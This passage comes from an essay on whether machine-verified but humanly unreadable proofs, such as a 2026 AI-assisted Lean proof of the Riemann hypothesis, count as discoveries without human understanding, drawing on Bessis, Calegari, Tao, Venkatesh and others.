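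De Toffoli and Duede could drop the demand for insight and keep the demand for intelligibility. A reader of the remainder proof can see what each part is for, whereas someone who spent 16 years on the Lean file might confirm every line and never see where the argument was going. This is a real difference, but it seems to affect what the reader understands, not how good a reason the reader has to believe the theorem.

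### What a single bit is worth

David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* that unreadable proofs don't add to the body of mathematics that other people can build on. He thinks this is a bigger problem than whether the proofs are correct. He wrote the essay months before Alpöge's announcement.

His main example concerns sphere packing. Maryna Viazovska proved in 2016 that a certain arrangement of equal spheres in eight-dimensional space is the densest possible, and she and several colleagues soon did the same for 24 dimensions. Early in 2026 the start-up Math Inc. used AI to produce a formal proof of these results in Lean, about 200,000 lines long. Many people who write formal mathematics were furious. Some had been working on the same formalisation for years and saw little they could use in the company's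 version.

Mathlib is useful because its contributors state definitions and theorems in a general form that fits the rest of the library. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich calls the work of turning a one-off formal proof into this form "canonization" and says it is extremely difficult and slow. According to Bessis, Math Inc. took the credit for being first and left little reason for anyone to do that work.

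Bessis also makes a point about credit that helps explain why the Riemann proof unsettled people. Solving a famous conjecture used to be reliable evidence that somebody had had a new idea, because people couldn't solve such problems without one. Machine proofs have made that evidence less reliable. Bessis imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis about a year later. The actual proof came sooner and is more than eight times as long.

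DeMillo and Lipton put the complaint in terms of information. To them, a proof that a machine has verified but nobody can read transmits a single bit, which is 1 for "verified" and 0 for "not verified". Together with Bessis's point, this gives the following argument:

1. An unreadable verified proof tells mathematicians only that its theorem is true.
2. Mathematicians value a proof for the methods, definitions and ideas that they can use elsewhere.
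3. So an unreadable proof adds almost nothing to mathematics, even if it is correct.

This again supports the claim about the goal, though DeMillo and Lipton also use it to deny that the result is a proof. Bessis is more cautious and grants that unreadable proofs may keep "significant residual value".

How useful the bit is depends on what people can do with it. Experts had accepted Viazovska's theorems for years and could read her own proofs, so they learned little from the verdict on the formal version. The verdict on the Riemann hypothesis was much more useful because it removed the "if" from hundreds of conditional theorems at once, including Schoenfeld's bound on the count of primes. Removing the "if" requires only that the hypothesis is true, so it didn't matter that nobody understood the proof.

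For example, Guy Robin showed in 1984 that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about adding up divisors. The divisors of 6 are 1, 2, 3 and 6, which add up to 12. Robin's statement is that the divisors of any whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than 1.781 × n × ln ln n, where 1.781 is a rounded constant and ln ln n means taking the natural logarithm twice. The divisors of 5,040 add up to 19,344, which is more than the limit of about 19,237. For 10,080, the sum is 39,312, which is below the limit of about 39,878. Until November, nobody could rule out a larger exception, but people can now say that 5,040 is the last one.

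The bit also changed the status of Gary Miller's 1976 test for primes, the original version of the Miller–Rabin test. The later test uses random trials, which don't amount to a proof, while Miller's used a fixed list of trials and assumed the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which also covers Dirichlet L-functions. Eric Bach showed in 1990 that under this assumption it is enough to try every number up to 2(ln n)². For a number n with 100 digits, that means at most about 106,000 trials. Alpöge's result removed the need for the assumption, so a number that had already passed all the trials is now provably prime, and nobody has to run them again.

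DeMillo and Lipton reply that, in practice, nobody goes through the literature removing the "if" clauses, and that an interesting conditional theorem remains valid whether or not the conjecture is true. The second point is correct but leaves out what changed. Robin's equivalence was always valid, but it didn't settle whether a larger exception existed.

Mathematicians have also worked hard to remove such clauses. In 1997 four of them proved, assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis, that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott then spent years on a proof without that assumption and posted it in 2013. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena became famous in 2002 for a fast test for primes that needs no unproved hypothesis. Number theorists have already begun to use the new result. *On the Fujii conjectures*, a paper from November 2026, cites Alpöge's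 note.

The bit doesn't settle everything that people associate with the Riemann hypothesis. The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats after six digits, the longest possible period for 7. Emil Artin's 1927 conjecture implies that infinitely many primes reach their longest possible period, and Christopher Hooley proved it in 1967 by assuming the hypothesis for a wider family of zeta functions. Alpöge's theorems don't cover the zeta functions Hooley needed, so Hooley's result is still conditional. *Landau's problems through ratios of L-functions* (2026) proves theorems about classical questions on primes by assuming a Riemann hypothesis and also open conjectures about averages of ratios of L-functions. *On the error term in Gauss's mean value formulas for class numbers* (2026) proves some bounds outright and another by assuming that certain L-functions have no zeros in a given region. The generalised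 hypothesis presumably implies that assumption, but somebody has to read both statements to make sure.

"One bit" is a strange measure here anyway. In information theory, a message carries less information the more its receiver expected it. A number theorist who was already 99% sure of the Riemann hypothesis learned only about a seventieth of a bit when the kernels accepted the proof. Yet number theorists had never treated 99% as good enough, so they kept writing "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" in their theorems.

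A follower of Thurston can object that the consequences are just more theorems, so the machine's verdict has added results without adding understanding. This would be fair if machines had proved the conditional theorems too, but people proved most of them, with arguments that other people understand. A reader of Robin's paper can see how the zeros of the zeta function control sums of divisors. The machine's verdict supplied the one premise this argument lacked.

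### Truths that may have no short proof

Every version of the demand for understanding faces another objection. If some theorems have only proofs that are too long or complicated for anyone to understand, then requiring discoverers to understand a proof means those theorems can never be discovered, even if a machine proves them and people rely on them.

Some theorems have only extremely long formal proofs. Suppose that every theorem of ZFC that takes n symbols to state had a proof of at most 10^(10^n) symbols. A computer could then settle whether any given statement is a theorem by listing every proof up to that length and checking whether one of them proves the statement. This would take absurdly long, but it would always finish. Results that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing published in 1936 imply that no program can do this for every statement, provided ZFC is consistent. So some theorems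 need longer proofs than that. The same reasoning rules out any other limit that a computer could calculate from n.

In the same year, Gödel announced what people now call his speed-up theorem. When mathematicians add suitably strong axioms to a system, they can prove new theorems and also prove some of the old ones in far fewer steps. For any amount of shortening that a computer could calculate, such as from 10^n steps to n steps, the proofs of infinitely many old theorems shorten by more than that.

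The earlier example was the statement that ZFC has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols, for some enormous k. Its proof in ZFC is very long, but adding the axiom that ZFC is consistent shortens it to a line or two, because a consistent system has no proof of 0 = 1 of any length. This partly reassures someone who demands understanding, since people can see why the statement is true even though its formal proofs from the usual axioms are unreadable. But the stronger system has theorems of its own whose shortest proofs are just as unreadable.

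These results don't identify any famous theorem that people will never be able to grasp. A proof's length is also a poor guide to whether people can understand it, because a person can often summarise a long calculation in a sentence. In 2016 a computer search showed that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red and blue so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, is all one colour, but that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) reports that the machine's record of the proof takes up about 200 terabytes and that checking it takes about two days on a modern computing cluster. Nobody will ever read the record, but the plan is easy to understand, since the computer divided the possible colourings into cases and ruled out each one.

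A defender of understanding could therefore say that people do understand this proof. They don't know why colouring fails at 7,825 rather than some other number, but there may be no reason beyond the cases the proof checks. If so, nothing is left to discover, and it would be odd to call the result undiscovered. If there is a better reason, finding it would be a second discovery. People already know that colouring fails at 7,825, and it seems natural to say that the team that ran the search discovered this.

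Yu and Jia think it plausible that AI systems are producing proofs that nobody could compress much. Gamburd distinguishes proofs that nobody has read from proofs that nobody could read. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came with a 166-page text. As far as Gamburd knew when he wrote, no one had read all of it, though people presumably could. He expects unreadable proofs before long, because AI companies train their systems mainly on the proof checker's verdict, which is the same for a clear proof and an obscure one.

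It isn't yet clear which kind Alpöge's proof is. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites from Quanta Magazine, says that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which suggests that specialists will recognise many of its parts. So the Riemann hypothesis probably does have a proof that people can grasp. But the objection depends only on the possibility that a machine will one day prove something important by an argument that no person could ever follow, and nothing in logic rules that out.

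### A readable version of every proof

Yu and Jia propose a compromise between people who reject unreadable proofs and people who are content to let machines lead. They would add a rule called the Human Understandability meta-axiom. It is "meta" because it is about proofs, whereas an ordinary axiom is about numbers or sets.

Under this rule, every person or program that checks a proof declares a budget β for the time, memory or mental effort they can spend, and a tolerance δ for how far a simplified version may depart from the meaning of the original. For every proof P and every such checker, there must be a simplified version with cost c ≤ β and departure d ≤ δ that the checker accepts. A number theorist might allow 200 hours and want every main idea but no routine calculations. A kernel with a large budget and a tolerance of zero would receive the complete proof.

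The idea is attractive because it lets machines keep the full proof while people get something they can read. But much depends on δ, and Yu and Jia admit that there is no standard way to measure how much meaning a summary loses. If a reader's tolerance is high enough, almost any summary will do. Alpöge's four-page note takes about an hour to read and conveys the central idea, so a generous reader could say that the Riemann proof already satisfies the rule, while a stricter one would say that it fails badly. The rule therefore can't settle the disagreement it was meant to settle, because people would disagree about δ instead.

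Their sketch of how the rule could work in practice raises another problem. They suggest replacing the deeper parts of a proof with cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters the file. A reader could use a hash to confirm that the omitted part is the one the kernel checked, but the hash wouldn't convey any of its ideas, so the shortened proof would be easier to check in pieces but no easier to understand.

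Yu and Jia also concede that some proofs may have no version that is both faithful and short enough for a person. Mathematics would then split into a part that people can understand and a part that they can't. If the rule were a condition of acceptance, mathematicians would have to reject theorems whose proofs every kernel accepts, and give up whatever follows from them, merely because no good summary exists. A readable summary also wouldn't make a theorem more certain, since readers would still rely on the kernel for everything the summary leaves out.

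The rule makes more sense as a goal for mathematicians once a theorem is verified. Park (2026), in *The Wandering Must Continue*, makes a more practical proposal along these lines. He accepts that a proof checker can establish a theorem, but fears that university administrators will conclude that they no longer need to pay anyone to understand it. He wants mathematical institutes to fund "comprehension residencies", whose holders would reconstruct and simplify major machine proofs and extract their ideas. Residents would have to give the institute an explanation instead of a publication.

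## How verified machine proofs have come to be understood

When an important machine proof appeared in May 2026, a group of mathematicians published an explanation the same day, without waiting for anyone to fund residencies. But mathematicians have only begun to explain the machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The main machine results of 2026 differ in how people checked them, how soon anyone understood them and what the effort to understand them produced.

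| Result | How people checked it | How soon they understood it | What further work added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's unit distance conjecture is false (May) | Mathematicians read the argument | The same day | A shorter proof, an explicit constant, a method for another problem |
| The Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions (July) | Direct calculation | The check at once, the idea within weeks | An account of where the example comes from |
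| Navier–Stokes solutions can blow up (September) | Lean | Only in part | The discovery that the paper and the Lean proof differ |
| The quasi-Riemann hypothesis (October) | Number theorists read the argument | About two weeks | Unsuspected links between known ideas |
| The Riemann hypothesis (November) | Lean and other kernels | Still in progress | Far shorter code, an extension to more zeta functions |

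### Two conjectures that turned out to be false

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs. If we shrink the grid so that a distance of 5 becomes 1, each point away from the edge has 12 others at distance one. Four lie straight along the grid, and eight lie 3 steps one way and 4 steps the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each pair contains two points, so there are about 6n pairs. If a distance of 65 becomes 1 instead, each point away from the edge has 36 others at distance one, and there are about 18n pairs. Once n is large enough, the best grids give more pairs than any fixed multiple of n, but fewer than n raised to any fixed power above 1, such as n^1.01. Most people expected that no arrangement could do essentially better.

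OpenAI's model found an infinite family of arrangements that beat the grids by a fixed power of n. On 20 May, the day of the announcement, Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin posted what they called a "short, digested, human-verified version". According to Kallel and El Louadi, the five mathematicians traced the proof's crucial ideas to earlier papers in algebraic number theory, a field far from Erdős's question about points in the plane. Sawin later supplied an explicit constant, and Gowers said he would recommend the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field. The Decoder reports that within a week other researchers had adapted the main technique to disprove another major conjecture.

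The last of these is the clearest benefit of reading the proof. Anyone who trusted the result could have cited it, but adapting a technique requires knowing what it is.

Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with the disputed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which came with a Lean proof. Four weeks after its release, at least three machine-made counterexamples from different laboratories were circulating, and some people in the public debate had decided who was right by asking language models. Kallel and El Louadi think the outcomes differed because qualified people had read the May proof and put it into a form others could judge, while only AI agents had reviewed the August one.

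The Jacobian conjecture complicates that explanation, because people accepted its refutation without needing a digested version. The conjecture concerns maps defined by polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Another polynomial map undoes this one by sending (u, v) to (u − v², v). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches area or volume near each point. In this example it is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1 at every point. According to the conjecture, any polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere can be undone by another polynomial map.

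A counterexample to the conjecture in three dimensions consists of three polynomials in three variables whose determinant is constant, and two different points that the polynomials map to the same point. The map then has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to two. In July 2026 Alpöge announced such a counterexample, which he had found with Claude, as 戴 and 张 (2026) recount in *黎曼猜想被证明了？*. It also refutes the conjecture in every higher dimension, because one can add variables that the map leaves unchanged.

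Terence Tao published an explanation that month, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. He noted that the example is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it. A computer algebra program can multiply out the determinant, and so can a patient person working by hand. People who have checked the example have therefore followed the entire proof, much as Cole's audience did when he multiplied his two factors. But they may still not know why anyone would write down those three polynomials, just as readers of McKay's proof may wonder how he thought of his lists.

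In a Fortune (2026) story about the counterexample, Kevin Buzzard says that someone who understands a result can hold it in their head and could rebuild it from the idea alone. By this test, people could know that the Jacobian conjecture is false, and know exactly how the refutation goes, before they understood it. Tao's explanation addresses the missing idea and didn't need to make the refutation more certain.

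The Jacobian case also suggests that the Connes case was so difficult because its formal statement was hard to check. Everyone in the field can read the Jacobian statement that two points have the same image, but few people can read 22 unfamiliar Lean definitions about von Neumann algebras and say whether they mean what Connes meant. The Riemann proof supports this explanation too. Far fewer people have read its logic than have read the unit distance proof, but no comparable dispute followed, because the formal statement was short and experts had vetted it long before.

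### Reading the Navier–Stokes and quasi-Riemann proofs

OpenAI's proof of 8 September concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Institute's problem asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. OpenAI proved that this can happen under a smooth outside force, which the official problem allows. Live Science reported in September 2026, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

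People worked on this proof more slowly than on the others, and Gamburd knew of nobody who had read the whole text. Readers' main contribution was to discover that the text and the Lean code use different arguments. This removed a reason to trust the written explanation, but the theorem remained as certain as before.

A dispute over credit for the proof began when hardly anyone could have understood all of it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the same equations with Alpöge and several AI systems, said that OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing of their unpublished work. OpenAI denied having seen that work. De Toffoli and Duede describe the dispute as one about the contributions of human mathematicians and AI. Both sides seem to have treated the result as a discovery, since people rarely fight over priority for something they think nobody has found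 yet.

Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof on 20 November that flows can blow up even without an outside force. Tao discusses it in a November 2026 post, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*

Number theorists had a much easier time with the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which was among the results OpenAI released on 6 October. It is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis because it requires only that the zeros all stay to the left of some line whose real part is less than 1, rather than lie on the line with real part 1/2. OpenAI's version covers other L-functions as well. If no zero has a real part above θ, the number of primes up to x differs from the known formula by roughly x^θ at most. For x = 10^1000, there are about 4 × 10^996 primes. If θ were 31/32, the error would be around 10^969, give or take a few powers of ten, and the formula would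 get about the first 25 digits right, compared with nearly 500 if θ were 1/2.

Specialists largely understood the argument by the time Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) appeared, 13 days after the release. Two of them, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, had pioneered some of the techniques the proof relies on, which probably explains much of the speed.

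Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one connects old concepts that nobody had thought to combine. Tao had said in March that part of the appeal of the Riemann hypothesis was that a proof would require new mathematics or a new connection. Nobody could have learned from a kernel which of these the proof would involve. A reader of the proof learns that number theory already had the necessary tools, which the theorem doesn't state.

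The result was useful before anyone understood it, though. Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that "the vast majority of consequences" of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker version. Those consequences hold if the weaker version is true, however it is proved.

### Competing for the simplest proof

OpenAI's October release also contained a separate proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. Such a zero would be a real number very close to 1 at which one of the L-functions equals zero. Nobody had found one or been able to rule them out. Mathematicians had proved that if such zeros existed, there would be infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. "It's all moot now," Andrew Granville told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI. Granville had spent decades trying to prove that these zeros don't exist,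 and he found the proof more emotional in some ways than the quasi-Riemann result.

That result had already made the separate proof unnecessary, since a line that keeps every zero away from 1 excludes these zeros too. Mathematicians kept studying the proof anyway and posted a series of simpler versions over the next month. Ben Green of Oxford produced one that Tao called "particularly elegant". Others, including Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, used AI models to simplify Green's version further. Barreto got it down to three pages, though he says the aim was to use more elementary tools and the short length was a side effect.

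Quanta Magazine describes this as an emerging competition that replaces the old race to be first. Tao had argued for such a change in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians that summer. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes passages in which Tao asks mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first to solve a problem and more on digesting proofs. He puts the highest value on canonicalization, in which a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

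AI models have helped people understand these proofs as well as produce them. Green reached his proof in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model and writes that "no human originality is claimed". Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who assembled another version, seldom reads AI papers directly. He asks an AI model for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and goes back with questions when he gets stuck, as he might with a human author. By the standard of Hamami and Morris, Kerr is doing what a reader must do, since he takes the top of the plan from someone else and reconstructs the rest, and whether he has grasped the plan doesn't depend on where it came from.

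Alpöge read OpenAI's proof about Landau–Siegel zeros too, and says he recognised it at once as Stepanov's argument without multiplicity, the part of that argument with no obvious counterpart among whole numbers. His timeline of the Riemann proof begins on 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release, with a determinant in the style of Stepanov. Within seven weeks he and Claude had found a substitute for multiplicity and proved the Riemann hypothesis. If his recollection is right, the most famous machine proof of 2026 came partly from a person's understanding of another one. Knowing only that a kernel had verified the earlier proof could not have given him that idea, because the absence of Landau–Siegel zeros was no help with the rest of the zeros.

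### From 17 million lines to 76,000

In the X post that Landymore quotes about the joke page count, Alpöge wrote, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end." Two days later, on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues from Anthropic released a far shorter Lean version that they had written with Claude. It proves all five of the original theorems and comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000.

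The number theorist Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo records these efforts in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). By 26 November the compact edition had passed all his checks, which included running six kernels on it and comparing its statements with the intended ones.

The compact edition is more than 200 times shorter than the original archive. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, someone could check it in under a month, compared with 16 years for the original. At a minute a line it would take a little over five months, and referees have spent longer than that on ordinary papers. So the objection that no person could survey the proof in practice had some force on 20 November, but had lost most of it by the time De Toffoli and Duede published their article in December. Their demand for insight is still unmet. The edition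 that its makers call readable is about four times as long as the compact one, so shortening a proof does not necessarily make it clearer.

Rubinstein has also written a guide to the proof, with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. It covers only the zeta function and is meant to follow the style of classical analytic number theory. The first version, dated 21 November, was 164 pages, and the second, a day later, was 265. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two supporting estimates. It then reduces the inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves, and identifies the facts it takes from the Lean code. It works out only the simplest case in full.

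The inequality puts an upper limit on a weighted sum over primes and their powers. In one such sum, described by Alpöge, each power n of a prime p contributes ln p times (X/n − 1), for every n up to X. For X = 10, the powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the total is 9.11. A smooth formula, X ln X − 1.577X, gives 7.25, so the difference is 1.86. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, this difference never grows much faster than √X in either direction. Edmund Landau proved a theorem in the early twentieth century that gives a converse and needs only the upper bound. If the difference never rises much above √X, however far it might fall below zero, then the zeta function has no zeros to the right of Riemann's line. The function's symmetry then rules out zeros to the left.

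To get the one-sided bound, Alpöge and Claude build a determinant from their chain of theta lifts and estimate its size from above and below. Both estimates have the same main term, which cancels to leave a one-sided inequality for a sum over primes. Landau's theorem then completes the argument.

This outline comes from Axiom Math's *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026), which applied the method to a larger family of functions nine days after Alpöge's release. A number field is made by adding solutions of polynomial equations, such as √2, to the fractions, and each field has its own zeta function. Axiom's theorem covers fields in which every version of the added numbers is real, along with some closely related fields. It doesn't cover the fields Hooley needed for Artin's conjecture, because some of those are made with cube roots, and 2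 has one real cube root and two complex ones.

*The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* uses a theorem by Cureton and Thorner that no zeros have a real part above 31/32, which replaces an older and weaker fact about zeros. It also relies on three published results without reproving them, and its Lean code checks only the steps from those results to the main theorems. So its theorems depend on human referees in a way that Alpöge's do not.

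People show that they understand a proof partly by extending its method to new cases. But the paper lists a company as its author, so it is hard to say which person, if any, has done this. Rubinstein's guide is better evidence that people are coming to understand the proof, though its author calls it a work in progress. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. They knew that the theorem was true and had come to find out how the proof works.

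### The proof that its author understands

Masullo's 940-page draft, *The Music of the Primes*, is the opposite case. Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, released it with a short blog post, *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026), during a meeting of the society's trustees. He wrote that the proof was "so far looking good" after Conrad had studied it for months. They had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish it before announcing anything. Vakil asked readers to check the draft, formalise it and fill any small gaps.

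Masullo had worked on it for 12 years, and the generalised hypothesis it addresses covers a wider range of functions than Alpöge's theorems, according to 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026). Masullo and Conrad knew it still had scattered gaps.

According to APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), Masullo's plan starts from André Weil's explicit formula, an equation with the primes on one side and the zeros on the other. In 1998 Alain Connes turned this into a trace formula, which adds up the diagonal entries of something like an infinite table, but he could do so only for finitely many primes at a time. Masullo splits the calculation up prime by prime and argues that all but finitely many primes contribute nothing, which leaves the case Connes had already dealt with. He then measures the functions involved so coarsely that only zeros inside a narrow vertical strip can show up. He can make the strip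 as narrow as he likes, so only the line with real part 1/2 remains.

A reader can follow this plan and see the purpose of each part, whether or not the argument works. Vakil said that Masullo would have to resolve the problems people had found using AI models before anyone could accept the proof (IANS, 2026). Those findings are not conclusive either. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago who blogs as Persiflage, doubted the proof for other reasons. He received several such analyses but didn't take them at face value, because he finds that ChatGPT often treats easily fixed errors as serious.

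Of the two claims, only Alpöge's was quickly verified. 戴 and 张, citing a Quanta Magazine report, write that on 20 November independent researchers had compiled Alpöge's code but were still checking whether it stated the right theorem. A day later the communities had certified it, and APPSO cites a Scientific American report in which Andrew Sutherland put the chance of an error at about zero. Masullo's argument had no certificate. 凤凰网科技's *黎曼猜想同日迎来两份证明* (2026) relays a report by the writer Azeem Azhar that people were trying to translate it into Lean. To finish the translation, they would have to find any steps that Masullo had not. By 25 November, Mowshowitz wrote, the manuscript was far from ready by Masullo's own account.

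If Masullo's plan succeeds, mathematicians will have a second proof and may well learn more from it than from 17 million lines of code. If it fails, parts of it may be worth keeping, as Kempe's plan was. But in November it was not grounds for dropping the hypothesis from a conditional theorem. Conrad could explain much of the argument without knowing from it that the hypothesis was true, and Sutherland, who did know it was true, couldn't explain why.

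### Found first and understood later

Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he didn't fully understand. Calegari disagrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), asking whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. Calegari thinks Conrad's attitude belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, whereas a proof's existence and its author's understanding of it "are clearly two quite different things" now.

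Calegari thinks that Alpöge "discovered" the proof, but in a more literal sense than mathematicians usually intend. Borrowing Litt's image, he writes that Alpöge found a book with a proof in it and took it off the shelf, so that everyone can now try to read it. When a reader objected, Calegari agreed that this made Alpöge sound too passive, and added that he didn't know how to judge the achievement. The objection was fair, because Alpöge had spent weeks working out which shelf the book must be on. Calegari is unsure how much credit Alpöge deserves, but he never suggests that the proof has yet to be discovered.

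Others also speak of the result as found and known while complaining that nobody understands it. Buzzard still called it a theorem when he said, in a remark that McBurnett quotes from The Register, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." De Toffoli and Duede put "proof" in quotation marks in the title of their article on the Riemann hypothesis, but the article opens by saying that AI disproved Erdős's conjecture and that OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem. They may only have been following common usage, but if so, common usage conflicts with their definition.

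In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, written in October before the Riemann proof existed, Najib Idrissi (2026) of Université Paris Cité explicitly distinguishes knowing that a result is true from understanding why. He imagines an AI system settling a question that has bothered him for years, with a proof that doesn't show him what makes the answer true. He would say that the work wasn't "done" yet "even though we know the result is true". He also insists that knowing a statement is true can have enormous value even if its proof explains nothing to him.

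These remarks come from a handful of people, most of whom expect somebody to understand the Riemann proof before long. They might speak differently about a theorem whose proof they had given up on understanding. For now, though, they use "proved" and "known" as soon as a proof has been checked, and discuss separately what they still want. Calegari likewise ends his post by placing the work after the proof: "Now the work on RH can begin."

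## Whether the machine's own understanding would be enough

Claude may already have done some of the work that Calegari thinks can now begin. Anyone who says a theorem stays undiscovered until somebody understands its proof has to decide whether Claude, which helped write the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, could be the one who understands it. If it could, the discovery may not have had to wait for a human reader.

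### Interviewing a machine

If understanding a proof means being able to summarise, repair and extend it, it shouldn't matter whether whoever or whatever does so has a brain. In *The “Artificial Mathematician” Objection*, Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2017) accordingly define understanding so that someone or something understands a piece of mathematics if they have the "particular abilities" considered appropriate and valuable for that piece in mathematical practice.

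They defend the definition in a dialogue in which a mathematician refuses to accept a computer as a colleague. She says that understanding requires a mind with the right mental picture. A philosopher asks how she would interview a candidate for a research post, and she admits that she could do it by asking questions in typed messages, without seeing the candidate. When he concludes that people recognise understanding by abilities, she objects that he is confusing a symptom with the trait itself. He then describes a person who has the right mental picture but no mathematical abilities, and she admits that she would be very sceptical. He asks why she should then believe someone who tells her that a candidate with all the abilities understands nothing, and she takes his point.

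Her objection still has some force, because a pupil who has memorised a rule can show some of the symptoms of understanding. A few more questions usually expose the pupil, but they may not expose a model that has read most of published mathematics and may have seen the answer to anything the interviewer asks. A new proof is a better subject for the interview, because nobody has published an explanation the model could repeat.

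Delarivière and Van Kerkhove also warn that anyone who defines understanding by what a thinker is made of could exclude other people in the same way. To exclude a machine fairly, a critic has to name a valued ability that it lacks. In 2017 that was easy, because computers searched blindly. Critics argued that they always would, since computers follow exact rules while mathematicians rely on analogies and hunches. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove answered that there may be no exact laws about clouds, but a computer can still simulate the weather by following exact laws for the air that clouds are made of. Similarly, a program could follow exact rules at a low level and reason informally at a higher one. Large neural networks now seem to do this. They run on ordinary arithmetic, yet Claude suggested a chain of √X theta lifts, the kind of analogy that critics thought computers could never draw.

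### Programs that understand programs

Stan Letovsky wrote a doctoral thesis in the 1980s on what it would take for a program to understand another program. He recalls it in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026). Here is a small program of the kind that a programmer understands at a glance:

```
total = 0
for x in xs:
    total = total + x * x
```

It goes through a list of numbers called `xs` and adds up their squares. Letovsky's system translated programs into a bare notation for functions, compared them with a library of familiar patterns, and replaced each pattern it recognised with a name. With "sum of squares" in the library, the program above shrinks to one line:

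```
total = sum_of_squares(xs)
```

A computer that runs this line replaces the name with its contents. The system did the opposite, which is why Letovsky describes recognition as computation in reverse.

He suggests judging proofs in the same way, by their length, not counting anything already in a shared library. Mathlib already contains the theorem that k! divides any product of k consecutive numbers, so the factoring proof about n³ − n can end by citing it. An unreadable machine proof might have an equivalent version that is much shorter by this measure, and a machine could look for it. Claude has already helped cut the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to 76,000.

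Length can't be the only criterion, though. The remainder proof about n³ − n takes one line in Lean but doesn't let anyone predict what happens with four consecutive numbers. Letovsky allows that there may be other criteria. He is less convincing when he compares the demand for insight to the way people change the standard whenever a machine passes a test of intelligence, because Thurston was already asking for insight in 1994, and mathematicians had wanted it from the proof of the four-colour theorem before that.

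### Mathematics as something people share

Akshay Venkatesh, a number theorist and 2018 Fields medallist, argues in *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines* (2025) that people are central to mathematics. He starts from Philip Davis and Reuben Hersh's definition of mathematics as the study of "mental objects with reproducible properties". A story changes as people pass it on, but someone who learns what a right angle is may forget it and is unlikely to remember a slightly different angle instead. Venkatesh concludes that communicability is part of the definition of mathematics.

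He also shows how badly a machine's reasoning can suit human minds. A group is usually defined by several rules for combining and undoing operations. A program called OTTER proved that a single rule is enough:

```
x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u
```

Anyone who knows basic group theory can check that the left side cancels down to u. OTTER proved the harder converse, that any operations obeying this rule form a group. Its proof has only about thirty lines, but Venkatesh prints the first three and challenges readers to work out how each leads to the next. Splitting the proof into smaller steps would make it easier to follow, but there would be too many of them.

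Someone who takes the Davis–Hersh definition strictly could argue that Claude's grasp of a proof doesn't count as mathematical understanding until people share it. Venkatesh doesn't make that argument. He is mainly interested in how machines will affect human mathematics. According to Gamburd, Venkatesh in 2022 set aside the question of whether a machine could reach mathematics beyond human comprehension.

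The strict view has trouble with a case that Venkatesh describes for another purpose. Whole numbers split into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If we allow √−5, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Gauss conjectured, in effect, that unique factorisation holds in only nine of the systems built from the square root of a negative number. Kurt Heegner, a high school teacher, published a proof in 1952. Mathematicians disregarded it until after his death, when they had other proofs and found that his was essentially valid. Heegner surely understood his proof in 1952, although he had failed to pass that understanding on.

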